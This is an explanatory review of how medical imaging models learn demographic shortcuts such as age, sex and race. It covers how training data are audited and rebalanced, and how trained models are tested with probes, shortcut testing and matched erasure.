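The direct effect was 2.4 to 24 times as large in the models as in the diagnoses. The largest ratio means little, because the effect on heart attack diagnoses was not distinguishable from zero. Part of the increase may come from turning risks into yes/no flags. *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that this step can make a group difference larger than it is in the true outcome. In the old/young example, the average predicted risks were 40% and 10%, but the model flagged 44% of old patients and no young ones.

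The schizophrenia result is still worrying, because earlier research found that doctors overdiagnose the disease in Black patients. Kashyap and colleagues therefore gave priority to reducing the direct effect. The spurious effect also grew, from −1.6 to −6.9 points, which they suggest may reflect differences in healthcare use. Of their results, this one comes closest to measuring race as a proxy for access to care, but the background factors also included gender.

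No remedy worked best for every disease. For schizophrenia, a careful choice of inputs removed the direct effect with almost no loss of AUROC (0.758 against 0.759). For diabetes, the best model without a direct or indirect effect had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.743 for the most accurate model.

Removing race and gender from the lupus model more than doubled the estimated direct effect of gender, from −3.8 to −8.9 points. This is odd, because gender can then influence the model only through its remaining inputs. The researchers had used only some of the clinical features to make the estimates more reliable, so the "direct" effect may include gender's influence through the features they left out. Estimates of separate paths can therefore help find likely problems, but they are too uncertain to certify that a model is fair.

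### A written specification

Before seeing any test results, a team should write down which uses of age and sex it considers acceptable. Brown and colleagues recommend consulting subject experts, patient groups and the literature to identify plausible links between each attribute and the disease. This record needs five entries, shown here for an invented glaucoma screening model.

| Entry | Example |
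|---|---|
| Attribute | Age at the time of the photograph, from the health record |
| Permitted paths | Age → glaucoma → optic disc. The model may not use age in place of signs of glaucoma, or any link created by recruitment. |
| Chosen measure | True positive and false positive rates at the referral cutoff, for patients under 60, 60 to 69, and 70 or over |
| Tolerated gap | At most 5 percentage points in either rate, with enough patients in each age group to detect a larger gap |
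| Expected deployment populations | Four named clinics, with the expected ages, glaucoma rates and cameras at each |

The entries depend on one another. If the team decided that the model may also use age as a risk factor, equalized odds would no longer be suitable, and calibration within each age group would be a better measure. The team would then need evidence that glaucoma rates by age are similar at all four clinics.

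## Auditing and correcting the training data

Once a team has written down which uses of age and sex it accepts, it can check whether the training data would encourage any others. The simplest check is a table that counts patients by label and attribute. For the hospital with 2,000 patients in the old/young example, the table looks like this:

| Patients | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
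| Old | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Young | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The odds of disease are six times as high among the old as among the young, so a model can gain accuracy by using age. The smallest cell also matters, because a model has only 100 young patients with the disease from whom to learn how it looks at that age. In the COVID-19 collections whose comparison patients were all young children, the cell for adults without COVID-19 was empty, so a model had no such patients to learn from.

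Some subgroups are too small to analyze. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (2025) describes a chest X-ray test set of 814 patients that included only two Alaska Native patients and three Pacific Islanders. The researchers left both groups out of their bias analysis.

Significance tests are little help in large datasets, where even weak correlations can be statistically significant. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tested 194,359 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and found that race and age were significantly associated with all ten findings they studied, and sex with eight. But the strongest correlation with sex that Jabbour and colleagues measured in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert was only 0.07. The 194,359 X-rays also came from 44,953 patients, so counting images overstates the amount of independent evidence.

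Teams should make the same table for scanners, hospitals and other aspects of data acquisition. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) advises that the mix of slide scanners should not depend on patients' age, although the mix of diagnoses may. A separate table for each hospital is also useful, because opposite associations can cancel out when developers pool the data. In the skin lesion archive, for example, the association between sex and melanoma reversed from one source to another.

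### How G-AUDIT scores an attribute

G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, also measures whether a model could read the attribute from an image, which a table doesn't show. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method gives each recorded attribute two scores, utility and detectability, before anyone trains a disease model.

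Utility measures how much an attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about a patient's label, and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the table above, H(Y) is 0.81 bits, and knowing a patient's age group reduces the uncertainty to an average of 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.09 bits. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the mutual information so that 0 means the attribute gives no information about the label and 1 means it determines the label.

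Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the data. It is the mutual information between the predicted attribute and the recorded one. To get the predictions, the researchers divide the data into several parts, train a network on all but one of them, and apply it to the part they left out. They repeat this until every case has a prediction from a network that did not train on it.

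The disease itself can distort this second score. In the table, 80% of ill patients are old, so a network that recognised only the disease could still guess age better than chance. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, which describes an earlier version of the method. They took unaltered skin photographs, labelled each as having or lacking an artefact that did not exist, and made the labels correlate with cancer. When the correlation was strong enough, networks predicted the labels well above chance by recognising cancer.

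G-AUDIT trains separate networks on ill and healthy patients so that the presence of disease can't help a network predict the attribute. This conditions on the label, which is a mistake when the data describe causes of the label. For example, injury and disease both raise the risk of death in intensive care, so death is a collider, and conditioning on it would link the two even if they are otherwise unrelated. For such tasks, G-AUDIT measures detectability without conditioning on the label.

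Pavlak and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how much an artefact harms a model's performance. They added artefacts such as noise and compression to skin photographs, varied the link between artefact and cancer, and trained a model on each version. Artefacts with higher utility tended to cause a larger drop in AUROC when the researchers reversed the link. Among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones did more harm.

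Neither score has a built-in threshold above which an attribute is dangerous, so G-AUDIT includes an optional calibration. The researchers add an obvious mark to the data, such as a watermark in a fixed position, and vary how often it agrees with the label. At each level of agreement, they train a disease model and test it on one set where the mark and label are linked as in the training data, and on another where the mark always contradicts the label. The difference in AUROC between the two sets estimates the worst-case drop in performance for an attribute with the same utility as the mark.

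### Acquisition details can matter more than demographics

Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, for the task of distinguishing malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
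| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size rank above age on both measures, although neither has anything to do with cancer. They probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The networks could recover the original image size even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) explains how a camera or clinic can become linked to cancer in the data. In one collection, a clinic for high-risk patients and a general practice with far fewer cancers had used different cameras, and one of the two often placed a ruler in the picture.

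Sex had almost no utility in this collection as a whole, so a model could gain little from using it. A model trained on only one of the sources could still learn it as a shortcut.

The calibration gave a worst-case AUROC loss of about 0.2 for the attributes with the highest utility. This is an approximate upper limit, because it assumes that the model detects the attribute perfectly and that the attribute's link to the label reverses completely. In data where half the lesions were malignant, a yes/no mark with a utility of 0.05 would agree with the label in only about 63% of cases. A real clinic is unlikely to have a mark that disagrees with the label every time.

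The researchers also audited 5,201 passages from clinical notes, in which models had to judge whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient. In two of three tasks, medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still perform differently across demographic groups, because all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black.

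The third audit covered 34,386 intensive care records used to predict death. As expected, highly detectable attributes included missing values, such as an absent temperature reading, and treatments such as ventilation, because the models receive much of this information directly as input. For some attributes, the worst-case loss was again as high as 0.2. An absent temperature reading may reflect how the staff worked, whereas ventilation is also a sign of how ill a patient is. G-AUDIT can't distinguish a legitimate predictor from a flaw in the data, so experts have to compare its ranking with the uses they have permitted.

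An audit limited to age, sex and race would have missed the highest-ranked risks in the skin lesion data. But G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes. ICT&health mentions a model that predicted gender from photographs of eyes mainly by detecting mascara, an attribute few medical datasets would record.

### Reweighting, resampling and matching

If a team has ruled out the use of age, it can remove the link between age and disease from the training data by changing how much each patient counts. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the weight for a patient with label Y and attribute Z:

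P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

The top of the fraction is the share of patients who would have this combination if label and attribute were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. For the old/young table, the weights are:

| Patients | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, ill | 400 | 250 | 0.625 |
| Old, healthy | 600 | 750 | 1.25 |
| Young, ill | 100 | 250 | 2.5 |
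| Young, healthy | 900 | 750 | 0.83 |

After weighting, 25% of each age group is ill, as at the second hospital in the worked example. An ideal model trained on the weighted data would give the same risks as the age-blind model, so it would be just as poorly calibrated within each age group at the first hospital. A team that accepts age as a risk factor should therefore not reweight this way.

Developers can multiply each patient's loss by the weight or draw patients in proportion to it, so that ill young patients appear 2.5 times as often as before. Drawing rare combinations more often is called oversampling. Subsampling instead discards patients from the common combinations. If developers kept all 100 ill young patients and discarded others until both age groups were the same size and had a 25% disease rate, only 800 of the 2,000 patients would remain.

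Matching pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of the same age and sex. In this example it would keep all 500 ill patients and 500 healthy ones. Matching on exact age also removes age differences within the broad groups, such as those between people of 65 and 85, which the weights in the table do not remove. But half the matched patients would be ill, compared with a quarter of the hospital's patients, so the developers would have to recalibrate the model's predicted risks before use.

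Giving the two age groups equal weight would change nothing here, since each already has 1,000 patients. Developers have to balance the combinations of age and label to break the link between them.

Schrouff and colleagues tested such balancing on images of handwritten digits, where the colour of a band of noise usually indicated whether the digit was large or small. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, balancing raised overall accuracy from 72% to 88%, and accuracy on the worst combination of colour and digit from 38% to 84%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that simple subsampling or reweighting could match the more complex methods of the time.

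Balancing is less suitable for causal prediction, where the inputs cause the label. Because the label is then a collider, selecting patients by label and attribute can create a new link between the attribute and the real causes. In an experiment by Schrouff and colleagues on predicting the helpfulness of product reviews, balancing made the model more robust but less accurate than it could have been.

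### Group-robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Developers first define groups, usually the combinations of label and attribute. If L₁ to L_k are the average losses in k groups, resampling the groups to equal size minimises

(L₁ + … + L_k) / k

whereas group DRO minimises

max(L₁, …, L_k)

The training program gives more weight to the groups with the highest current loss. In the old/young example, these would probably include the ill young patients, whom the age-reading model missed entirely.

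Group DRO can fail in large networks, which can memorise their training data. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with ordinary settings did no better than standard training on the worst group. Both networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so no group had a high loss left for group DRO to reduce. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst group and 91.8% on average, compared with 25.0% and 94.6% for standard training.

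Small groups are the easiest to memorise. In another dataset, of birds on land and water backgrounds, the smallest group had 56 training images. Even with a strong penalty against memorising, accuracy in that group was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. The gap in the largest group was 1.0 point. Oversampling carries a similar risk because it repeatedly shows the network the same few patients.

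### Choosing which groups to balance

Balancing the data by sex may not close a performance gap between men and women. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Researchers had tried to close the gap by resampling the data by sex, but failed. Olesen and colleagues later found that the model used chest drains and ECG wires as shortcuts, and that men and women differed in how often they had them. Once the test data were balanced for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

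Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with CheXpert images. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was a pacemaker. In the training data, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the label in 95% of images from one sex and 80% from the other. A model trained in the standard way was 90% accurate on similar data, with a gap of about 12 points between the sexes. It was only 66% accurate on data where pacemakers and fluid were unrelated.

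The researchers repeated the experiment on three other datasets and compared four correction methods, including resampling and group DRO. When they defined groups only by the attribute that showed the gap, such as sex, performance fell in 10 of 16 experiments and did not change in four. Defining groups by the shortcut and the label worked much better. With those groups, resampling and group DRO averaged 77.9% accuracy across the datasets for the worse-off group (men or women, in the X-ray data), compared with 70.5% for standard training and 69.9% when the groups were defined by sex and label, or their equivalents. A developer who finds a gap therefore needs to look for its cause before balancing the groups.

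Errors in the group labels did less harm than choosing the wrong attribute. Performance began to fall when more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but resampling and group DRO still beat standard training.

Balancing one attribute can also leave another shortcut in place. When Schrouff and colleagues added a second misleading cue to their digit images and balanced only the first, accuracy on neutral images was 65% overall and 56% in the worst group.

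Balancing every attribute at once soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, four age bands, three racial groups, two scanners and two labels make 96 cells. Alloula and colleagues found that splitting groups more finely did no significant harm, but they split each group only a little. Very small cells produce extreme weights. If only five of the 1,000 young patients in the old/young table were ill, instead of 100, each of the five would have a weight of about 40, and one wrong diagnosis among them would count as much as 40 patients with a weight of 1.

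### Distorted and synthetic images

Wang and colleagues (2024) used an approach that needs no group labels. They augmented the training images by randomly rotating, skewing, shrinking and warping them, hoping to make demographic attributes harder to detect than disease. The data were chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 1,195 brain MRI scans from 272 people.

| Attribute | AUROC, original images | AUROC, distorted images |
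|---|---|---|
| Black patients, chest X-ray | 0.954 | 0.826 |
| Age 60 to 80, chest X-ray | 0.795 | 0.581 |
| Sex, chest X-ray | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Age over 75, brain MRI | 0.655 | 0.535 |
| Sex, brain MRI | 0.856 | 0.555 |

The average AUROC for detecting disease on chest X-rays fell only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724. But the gaps in error rate between groups also shrank only a little, from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points for race, from 20.8 to 17.9 for age and from 2.7 to 2.1 for sex, all with wide confidence intervals. The gap for sex showed the largest relative improvement, although the networks could still identify patients' sex almost perfectly, so hiding the attribute can't fully explain the improvement.

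On brain scans, the gap in error rate for detecting Alzheimer's disease fell from 27.3 to 12.8 points between age groups and from 25.8 to 17.8 points between the sexes. But neither age nor sex was significantly associated with the disease in this dataset, so a demographic shortcut may explain little of the original gaps. The test set also had only 243 scans. Wang and colleagues found that no method, including balancing, was consistently best across measures and groups.

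Developers can also add artificial images for combinations of disease and attribute that have few examples. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted an image generator to produce skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans for chosen combinations. They trained it by sampling rare combinations more often and used physicians' choices between pairs of images to teach it what each disease should look like. They then trained classifiers on real and generated images, with more weight on groups where accuracy was low.

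On chest X-rays, the classifier trained with images from an ordinary generator had an AUROC of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men. Using FairGen's images instead raised the AUROC for men to 0.74. FairGen also led to the smallest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier predicted disease, but four of the five competing generators led to a smaller gap in true positive rates.

In a blinded review of 20 image pairs of each type, an expert judged the generated image a better match for the disease than the real one in 85% of skin pairs, 55% of chest pairs and 25% of brain pairs. Realistic images can still repeat a flaw in the data. The X-ray classifier had to recognise COVID-19 as well as older diseases, but CheXpert predates COVID-19, so the COVID-19 images had to come from a different collection. A classifier could use differences between the collections as a shortcut, and a generator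 could copy them.

Synthetic images also add little new information about patients who are rare in the real data. Only 10.6% of the 2,150 real skin images (about 228) showed dark skin, and these were spread over five diseases. The generator had to learn how each disease looks on dark skin from these images, its earlier training and the physicians' preferences.

### Biased labels and differences in appearance

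Balancing changes how often each combination of label and attribute appears, but it doesn't change the labels or the images. If doctors missed half the cases of a disease in young patients, those cases are still labeled healthy, whatever weight they get. If a disease looks different in men and women, a model may still need to know the patient's sex to interpret a scan, even when the disease is equally common in both sexes in the balanced data.

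Balancing can also fail when the label and the attribute both affect the same feature. In another of Schrouff and colleagues' digit experiments, the colour of the noise depended on both the digit and the attribute. Balancing made the attribute and the digit unrelated, but the colour still gave information about the digit. On neutral images, the network was 67% accurate overall and got virtually every image in the worst group wrong. A similar problem could arise in glaucoma, since both age and the disease change the optic disc.

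*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method for telling when balancing is enough. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct each group's data, and estimates from the learning curve how many examples the group requires. If the combined data are no harder to learn than the separate groups, the paper recommends balanced sampling. If combining the groups makes learning harder, it recommends collecting more data from the disadvantaged group. If examples with the same label are harder to learn in one group than in another, the label may mean different things in each, and another label may be better.

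They tested the last case on insurance data where healthcare costs served as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown that this label understates the needs of Black patients, although models predict costs equally well for Black and White patients. With 1,024 patients, AEquity's estimates of the number of examples required for high-cost Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. There was no clear difference when the number of active chronic conditions replaced costs as the label. A difference in difficulty could also arise because a disease looks different in the two groups, so it is a reason to examine the label but doesn't prove that the label is biased.

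## Testing whether a trained model relies on an attribute

An audit of the training data shows which shortcuts a model could learn, but not whether it learned them. Comparing the trained model's performance between groups does not show this either. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) points out that a performance gap between images with and without a suspected shortcut may come from other differences between the images. To show that a model relies on an attribute, researchers have to change the model's information about that attribute and check whether its predictions change.

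### Probes

The easiest test is a probe, which can show that a model encodes an attribute but not that the model relies on it. A researcher freezes a trained disease model and trains a small model to predict the attribute from the disease model's internal features, as Banerjee and colleagues did for race.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without reference points. Brown and colleagues probed models that detect fluid around the lungs, and the predicted ages were off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the average age for every patient gave an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The disease models therefore encoded age, but much less precisely than the images would allow.

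Even a perfect probe would show only encoding. The last layer of a disease model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the features:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Suppose z₁ measures fluid, z₂ measures age, and the disease model's weight on z₂, w₂, is zero. A probe can predict age from z₂, but changing z₂ would not change any disease score. The probe learns its own weights, which may differ from those of the disease model.

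Wong, Pegios and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, compare the weights of the layer that predicts disease with those of a layer trained to predict an attribute, such as the scanner. If the two layers weight the features in similar ways, the disease model is probably using information about the attribute. The method detected shortcuts that the researchers had planted. However, the weights could also be similar because the disease and the attribute change the same features.

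Balancing the training data can reduce a model's reliance on an attribute while hardly changing how well a probe predicts that attribute from the model's features. Achara and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CheXpert images to detect fluid around the lungs. In the most skewed training set, all but 50 images showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. A probe predicted sex from the features of the network trained on this set with an AUROC of 0.92. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 for a network trained on balanced data, although that network was much more accurate on its worst combination of sex and diagnosis. With another network design, balancing lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.76, so encoding and reliance sometimes decrease together.

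Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, looked for a relationship between encoding and performance gaps. They used Rad-DINO, a foundation model, which is a large network that developers train once on many images and then adapt to particular tasks. They kept it frozen and compared three ways of predicting eight MIMIC-CXR labels, such as pneumonia, from its features: a linear layer, a small network, and attention pooling, which combines features from four of the model's layers.

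Attention pooling was the most accurate for all eight labels. It also encoded race most strongly, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for the linear layer and 0.77 to 0.83 for the small network. But the differences in performance between groups did not follow the same order. For example, attention pooling had a smaller racial gap than the linear layer for lung lesions, but consistently larger gaps for pneumonia.

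The researchers then varied which layers they pooled. The early layers encoded race most weakly, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, yet produced some of the largest gaps. A set of evenly spaced layers encoded race more strongly, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95, and also produced some of the largest gaps. The size of the gaps therefore seems unrelated to how strongly the layers encode race.

Gupta and colleagues measured the gaps only in AUROC, but a model can rely on an attribute even when that gap is zero. In the old/young example, the model that relied on age had an AUROC of 0.80 in both age groups, yet it missed every ill young patient. Yang and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.82 between encoding and fairness gaps in other chest X-ray models, so the relationship appears to vary between models and tasks. A probe can help choose which attributes to test more closely, but it can't replace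 that testing.

### Running many detectors at once

When one probe is inconclusive, combining several methods might give a more reliable result. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for doing this and evaluates 13 of its detectors. Most need only a model's features, the disease labels and the sensitive attribute.

Cajas and colleagues first generated artificial features, some with a planted difference between two groups and some with none. Three detectors reported a shortcut in every dataset without a planted difference: a search for a "bias direction" that separates the groups, a search for small subsets of features that suffice for a prediction, and a check of demographic parity. Four others never reported a shortcut in the artificial data, even when the planted difference was very large. The researchers explain that these four depend on how a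 model trains or what it predicts, which the artificial features did not reproduce.

Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors in this experiment to agree eliminated the false alarms, but it also missed the weakest planted shortcut. On real X-rays from CheXpert, the three unreliable detectors inflated the count. Across seven models, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, and six or seven flagged race. Without those three, three to five of the remaining ten flagged sex, and three or four flagged race.

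Even the adjusted counts may be too high. A fourth detector, based on frequency analysis, gave a false alarm every time on artificial features with 512 dimensions, and Rad-DINO's features have 768. With that detector also excluded, only one of the remaining nine flagged race in Rad-DINO's features on MIMIC-CXR.

The package's probe did not flag race in any of the models, but a negative probe result is weak evidence that a model does not encode an attribute. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the features encode race in a form that a linear probe can't detect. However, Gupta and colleagues' linear probe predicted race from Rad-DINO's features on the same X-ray collection with an AUROC of almost 0.9. Cajas and colleagues had only about 1,273 images with race labels from that collection, combined all patients who were not White into one group, and applied a fixed cutoff to the probe's score.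 Any of these could explain the negative result.

Since most of the detectors measure encoding, even agreement between them would not establish reliance, as Cajas and colleagues acknowledge.

### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues' method, shortcut testing or ShorT, deliberately changes how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether its fairness changes too. For age, it works as follows:

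1. Add a second output, the "age head", to the disease model. Both outputs use the same internal features.
2. Train the model on both tasks, but multiply the age head's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor, λ.
3. Repeat the training with many values of λ and several random starting points.
4. Freeze each model and train a probe to predict age. Its average error measures how strongly the model encodes age.
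5. Measure each model's unfairness, then calculate the correlation between encoding and unfairness across the models.

The factor works through the gradient, the set of adjustments to a model's internal numbers that would most quickly change its error. The shared layers receive

gradient of the disease loss + λ × gradient of the age loss

With a positive λ, training adjusts the shared layers to make age easier to predict. At zero, the age head has no influence on those layers, so the result is an ordinary disease model. A negative λ reverses the age gradient, so training removes information about age. Here the reversal is part of a test for shortcut learning, though developers also use it as a remedy. Brown and colleagues trained 125 models per experiment, using 25 values of λ with five random starting points each.

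To measure unfairness without dividing patients into age groups, they fitted one curve to the true positive rate by age and another to the false positive rate. Each curve is a logistic regression, whose slope b is the change in the logarithm of the odds per year of age. Their measure is the average size of the two slopes:

s = (|b for true positives| + |b for false positives|) / 2

A value of 0 means no steady trend with age. Over ten years, a slope of 0.038 multiplies the odds by e^0.38, or about 1.46. With that slope, a model that detected 60% of cases at age 50 would detect about 69% at age 60.

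The researchers excluded models with an AUROC below 0.8. The table gives the correlations for the rest. Race was a yes/no attribute in the enlarged-heart models, so there they measured unfairness by equalized odds instead.

| Disease and training data | Attribute | Measure of encoding | Correlation with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | Error in years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
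| Fluid around the lungs, biased data | Age | Error in years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, balanced data | Age | Error in years | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | AUROC | 0.469 | < 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | Error in years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The sign of the correlation with unfairness is easy to misread because its meaning depends on how encoding is measured. A higher error in predicting age means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation means that models with less information about age were fairer. For race, encoding is measured by AUROC, which is higher when encoding is stronger, so a positive correlation points to a shortcut.

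The results for fluid around the lungs are what a working test should produce. The correlation was strongest when the researchers had strengthened the link between age and disease, and it was not significant when they had removed that link. The original data gave a weak but significant correlation, although patients with fluid were only about three years older on average than those without.

That weak result may have another explanation. In the original data, reducing the encoding of age made the models slightly fairer but also less accurate. A less accurate model can have a smaller gap because it detects less disease in everyone, and the cutoff at 0.8 removes only the worst models. Brown and colleagues saw no such trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the enlarged-heart experiment, which makes that result more convincing.

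The acne model came from a dermatology system that distinguishes many skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Yet Brown and colleagues found no significant correlation between how strongly age was encoded and unfairness. They suggest other causes for the performance gap, such as acne looking different in older people, too few examples from that age group, or poorer labels.

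This is a useful warning against blaming every gap on a shortcut, but the negative result is tentative. The correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for fluid around the lungs. The p-value also depends on how many models the researchers train, and the same correlation would have been significant with twice as many.

Brown and colleagues state that ShorT detects whether a shortcut is present in a training setup but does not measure its strength. The result can be misleading if changing λ does not vary the encoding widely, or if some groups are too small to measure fairness reliably. The method also requires access to the training data and enough computing power to train dozens of models.

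### The matched erasure test

Sharma's matched erasure test is meant to distinguish a shortcut from an overlap, in which disease and age change the image in similar ways. It requires only one frozen model and each patient's age, sex and diagnosis.

The test treats an image's features as a point in a space with many dimensions. The difference between the average features of men and women gives a direction for sex. The difference between people aged 60 or over and younger people gives a direction for age. After adjusting these to two perpendicular directions of length one, s and a, the researcher removes both from the features x:

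x′ = x − (x·s)s − (x·a)a

The researcher then trains one simple disease classifier on the original features and another on the reduced ones, and compares their AUROCs. In Sharma's study, erasure lowered AUROC in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and disease. By itself, this drop could come from either a shortcut or an overlap.

To tell them apart, the researcher pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years, then repeats the erasure on the pairs alone. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis in these data, so losing a shortcut through them should not reduce the model's performance. If erasing the two directions also removes evidence of disease, performance should still fall.

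Removing any two directions can cost a little accuracy, so the test needs a baseline. The researcher randomly reassigns age and sex among the matched patients, builds new directions from the shuffled data and removes those instead:

excess cost = cost of removing the real directions − average cost of removing the shuffled ones

Sharma averaged this excess over 20 random pairings, since a single pairing can be unrepresentative.

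On PAPILA, the drop of up to 0.09 disappeared after matching by age. The classifiers still had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes, so they had also learned real signs of glaucoma. Sharma could not also match by sex because there were only 79 pairs.

The results for an enlarged heart show why matching by age alone can mislead. Sharma tested three models on chest X-rays from the NIH collection. After matching by age, an excess of 0.002 to 0.008 remained, and it appeared in at least 18 of the 20 pairings for every model. When Sharma also matched by sex, which left 1,494 pairs, the excess was within 0.0005 of zero. The remaining excess had therefore come from sex, which these models encoded almost perfectly. An auditor who matched only by age might have wrongly concluded that an enlarged heart and ageing look alike on an X-ray.

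### Checks with planted answers

A test that finds no overlap is informative only if it would have found one. Sharma therefore ran it on data with known answers.

As a check, Sharma strengthened the link between age and glaucoma in ODIR-5K, another collection of retinal photographs, by replacing some of the healthy eyes with younger ones. This widened the average age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, the loss in performance from erasure in all patients rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess after age matching hardly changed, going from 0.006 to 0.005, because matching removed the added link.

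Another check created an artificial overlap by shifting the features of diseased patients along the age direction, regardless of their real age. A shift of half a standard deviation produced an excess performance loss of 0.024 on chest X-rays and 0.007 on retinal photographs, and the excess appeared in every pairing.

The test also produced false positives when Sharma planted labels that depended on age as a pure shortcut. It detected an overlap in three of six trials with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and in none of six with RETFound. The false excesses reached about 0.005, so Sharma treats that as the test's resolution. With matching for both age and sex, every excess in the real data was within 0.001 of zero.

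The test is better at ruling out a large, simple overlap than a subtle one. In the planted overlap on retinal photographs, erasure reduced performance by 0.125 across all patients, but the matched excess was only 0.007 because the classifier could recover much of the erased signal from related features. In another version, where the label depended directly on a feature's position along the age direction, the test found no overlap. Real changes to the optic disc could affect many related features in the same way. Sharma's conclusion that demographic shortcuts best explain all the drops in performance is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out some overlap.

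For cataract, erasure lowered the AUROC of every model by about 0.01 in all patients but had almost no effect on age-matched pairs. Under Sharma's definition, a drop that disappears after matching is a shortcut, so the models have a small one for cataract. The paper nevertheless describes cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut, based on that result in matched pairs and the models' AUROC of about 0.96 there.

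Erasure may also leave some information about the attribute in the features. After Sharma removed the age direction from the PAPILA features, a linear probe could no longer distinguish people over 60 from younger ones, but a small neural network still could, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.80. The test therefore measures how much a simple classifier gains from age and sex, and a more flexible model may gain more.

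Even a clear result does not make the use of age unacceptable, since a team may have permitted age as a risk factor.

### Testing from scores alone

Hospitals that buy a model often can't inspect its features. Sharma offers two measures that need only the model's risk scores and the patients' ages and diagnoses.

One test is the rank correlation between the model's score and age among people without the disease. For glaucoma, it was 0.26 to 0.30 on PAPILA and 0.07 to 0.11 on ODIR-5K, where age and glaucoma are less strongly linked. The ten healthy PAPILA eyes that RETFound scored highest came from people about 15 years older than the ten it scored lowest. An ophthalmologist who did not know the ages or scores found no clear difference in how glaucomatous the two sets looked, but 20 eyes are too few to rule out a modest difference.

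The other measure is the AUROC on all patients minus the AUROC on age-matched pairs. In the old/young example, the age-reading model has an AUROC of 0.86 on all patients and 0.80 on matched pairs, a drop of 0.06. The age-blind model has an AUROC of 0.80 on both, so its drop is zero.

These measures can show that a model's scores depend on age, but not why. If normal ageing makes an optic disc look more like one with glaucoma, a model that uses only the disc's appearance will also give older healthy people higher scores.

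### Retesting after fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a foundation model by fine-tuning it, which means training some of its own layers further on the new task. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks of layers and repeated the tests with three random starting points.

| Measure | PAPILA, frozen | PAPILA, fine-tuned | ODIR-5K, frozen | ODIR-5K, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
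| AUROC for glaucoma | 0.826 | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.827 | 0.910 to 0.912 |
| Correlation of score and age, eyes without glaucoma | 0.26 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Drop in AUROC on age-matched pairs | 0.042 | 0.097 to 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

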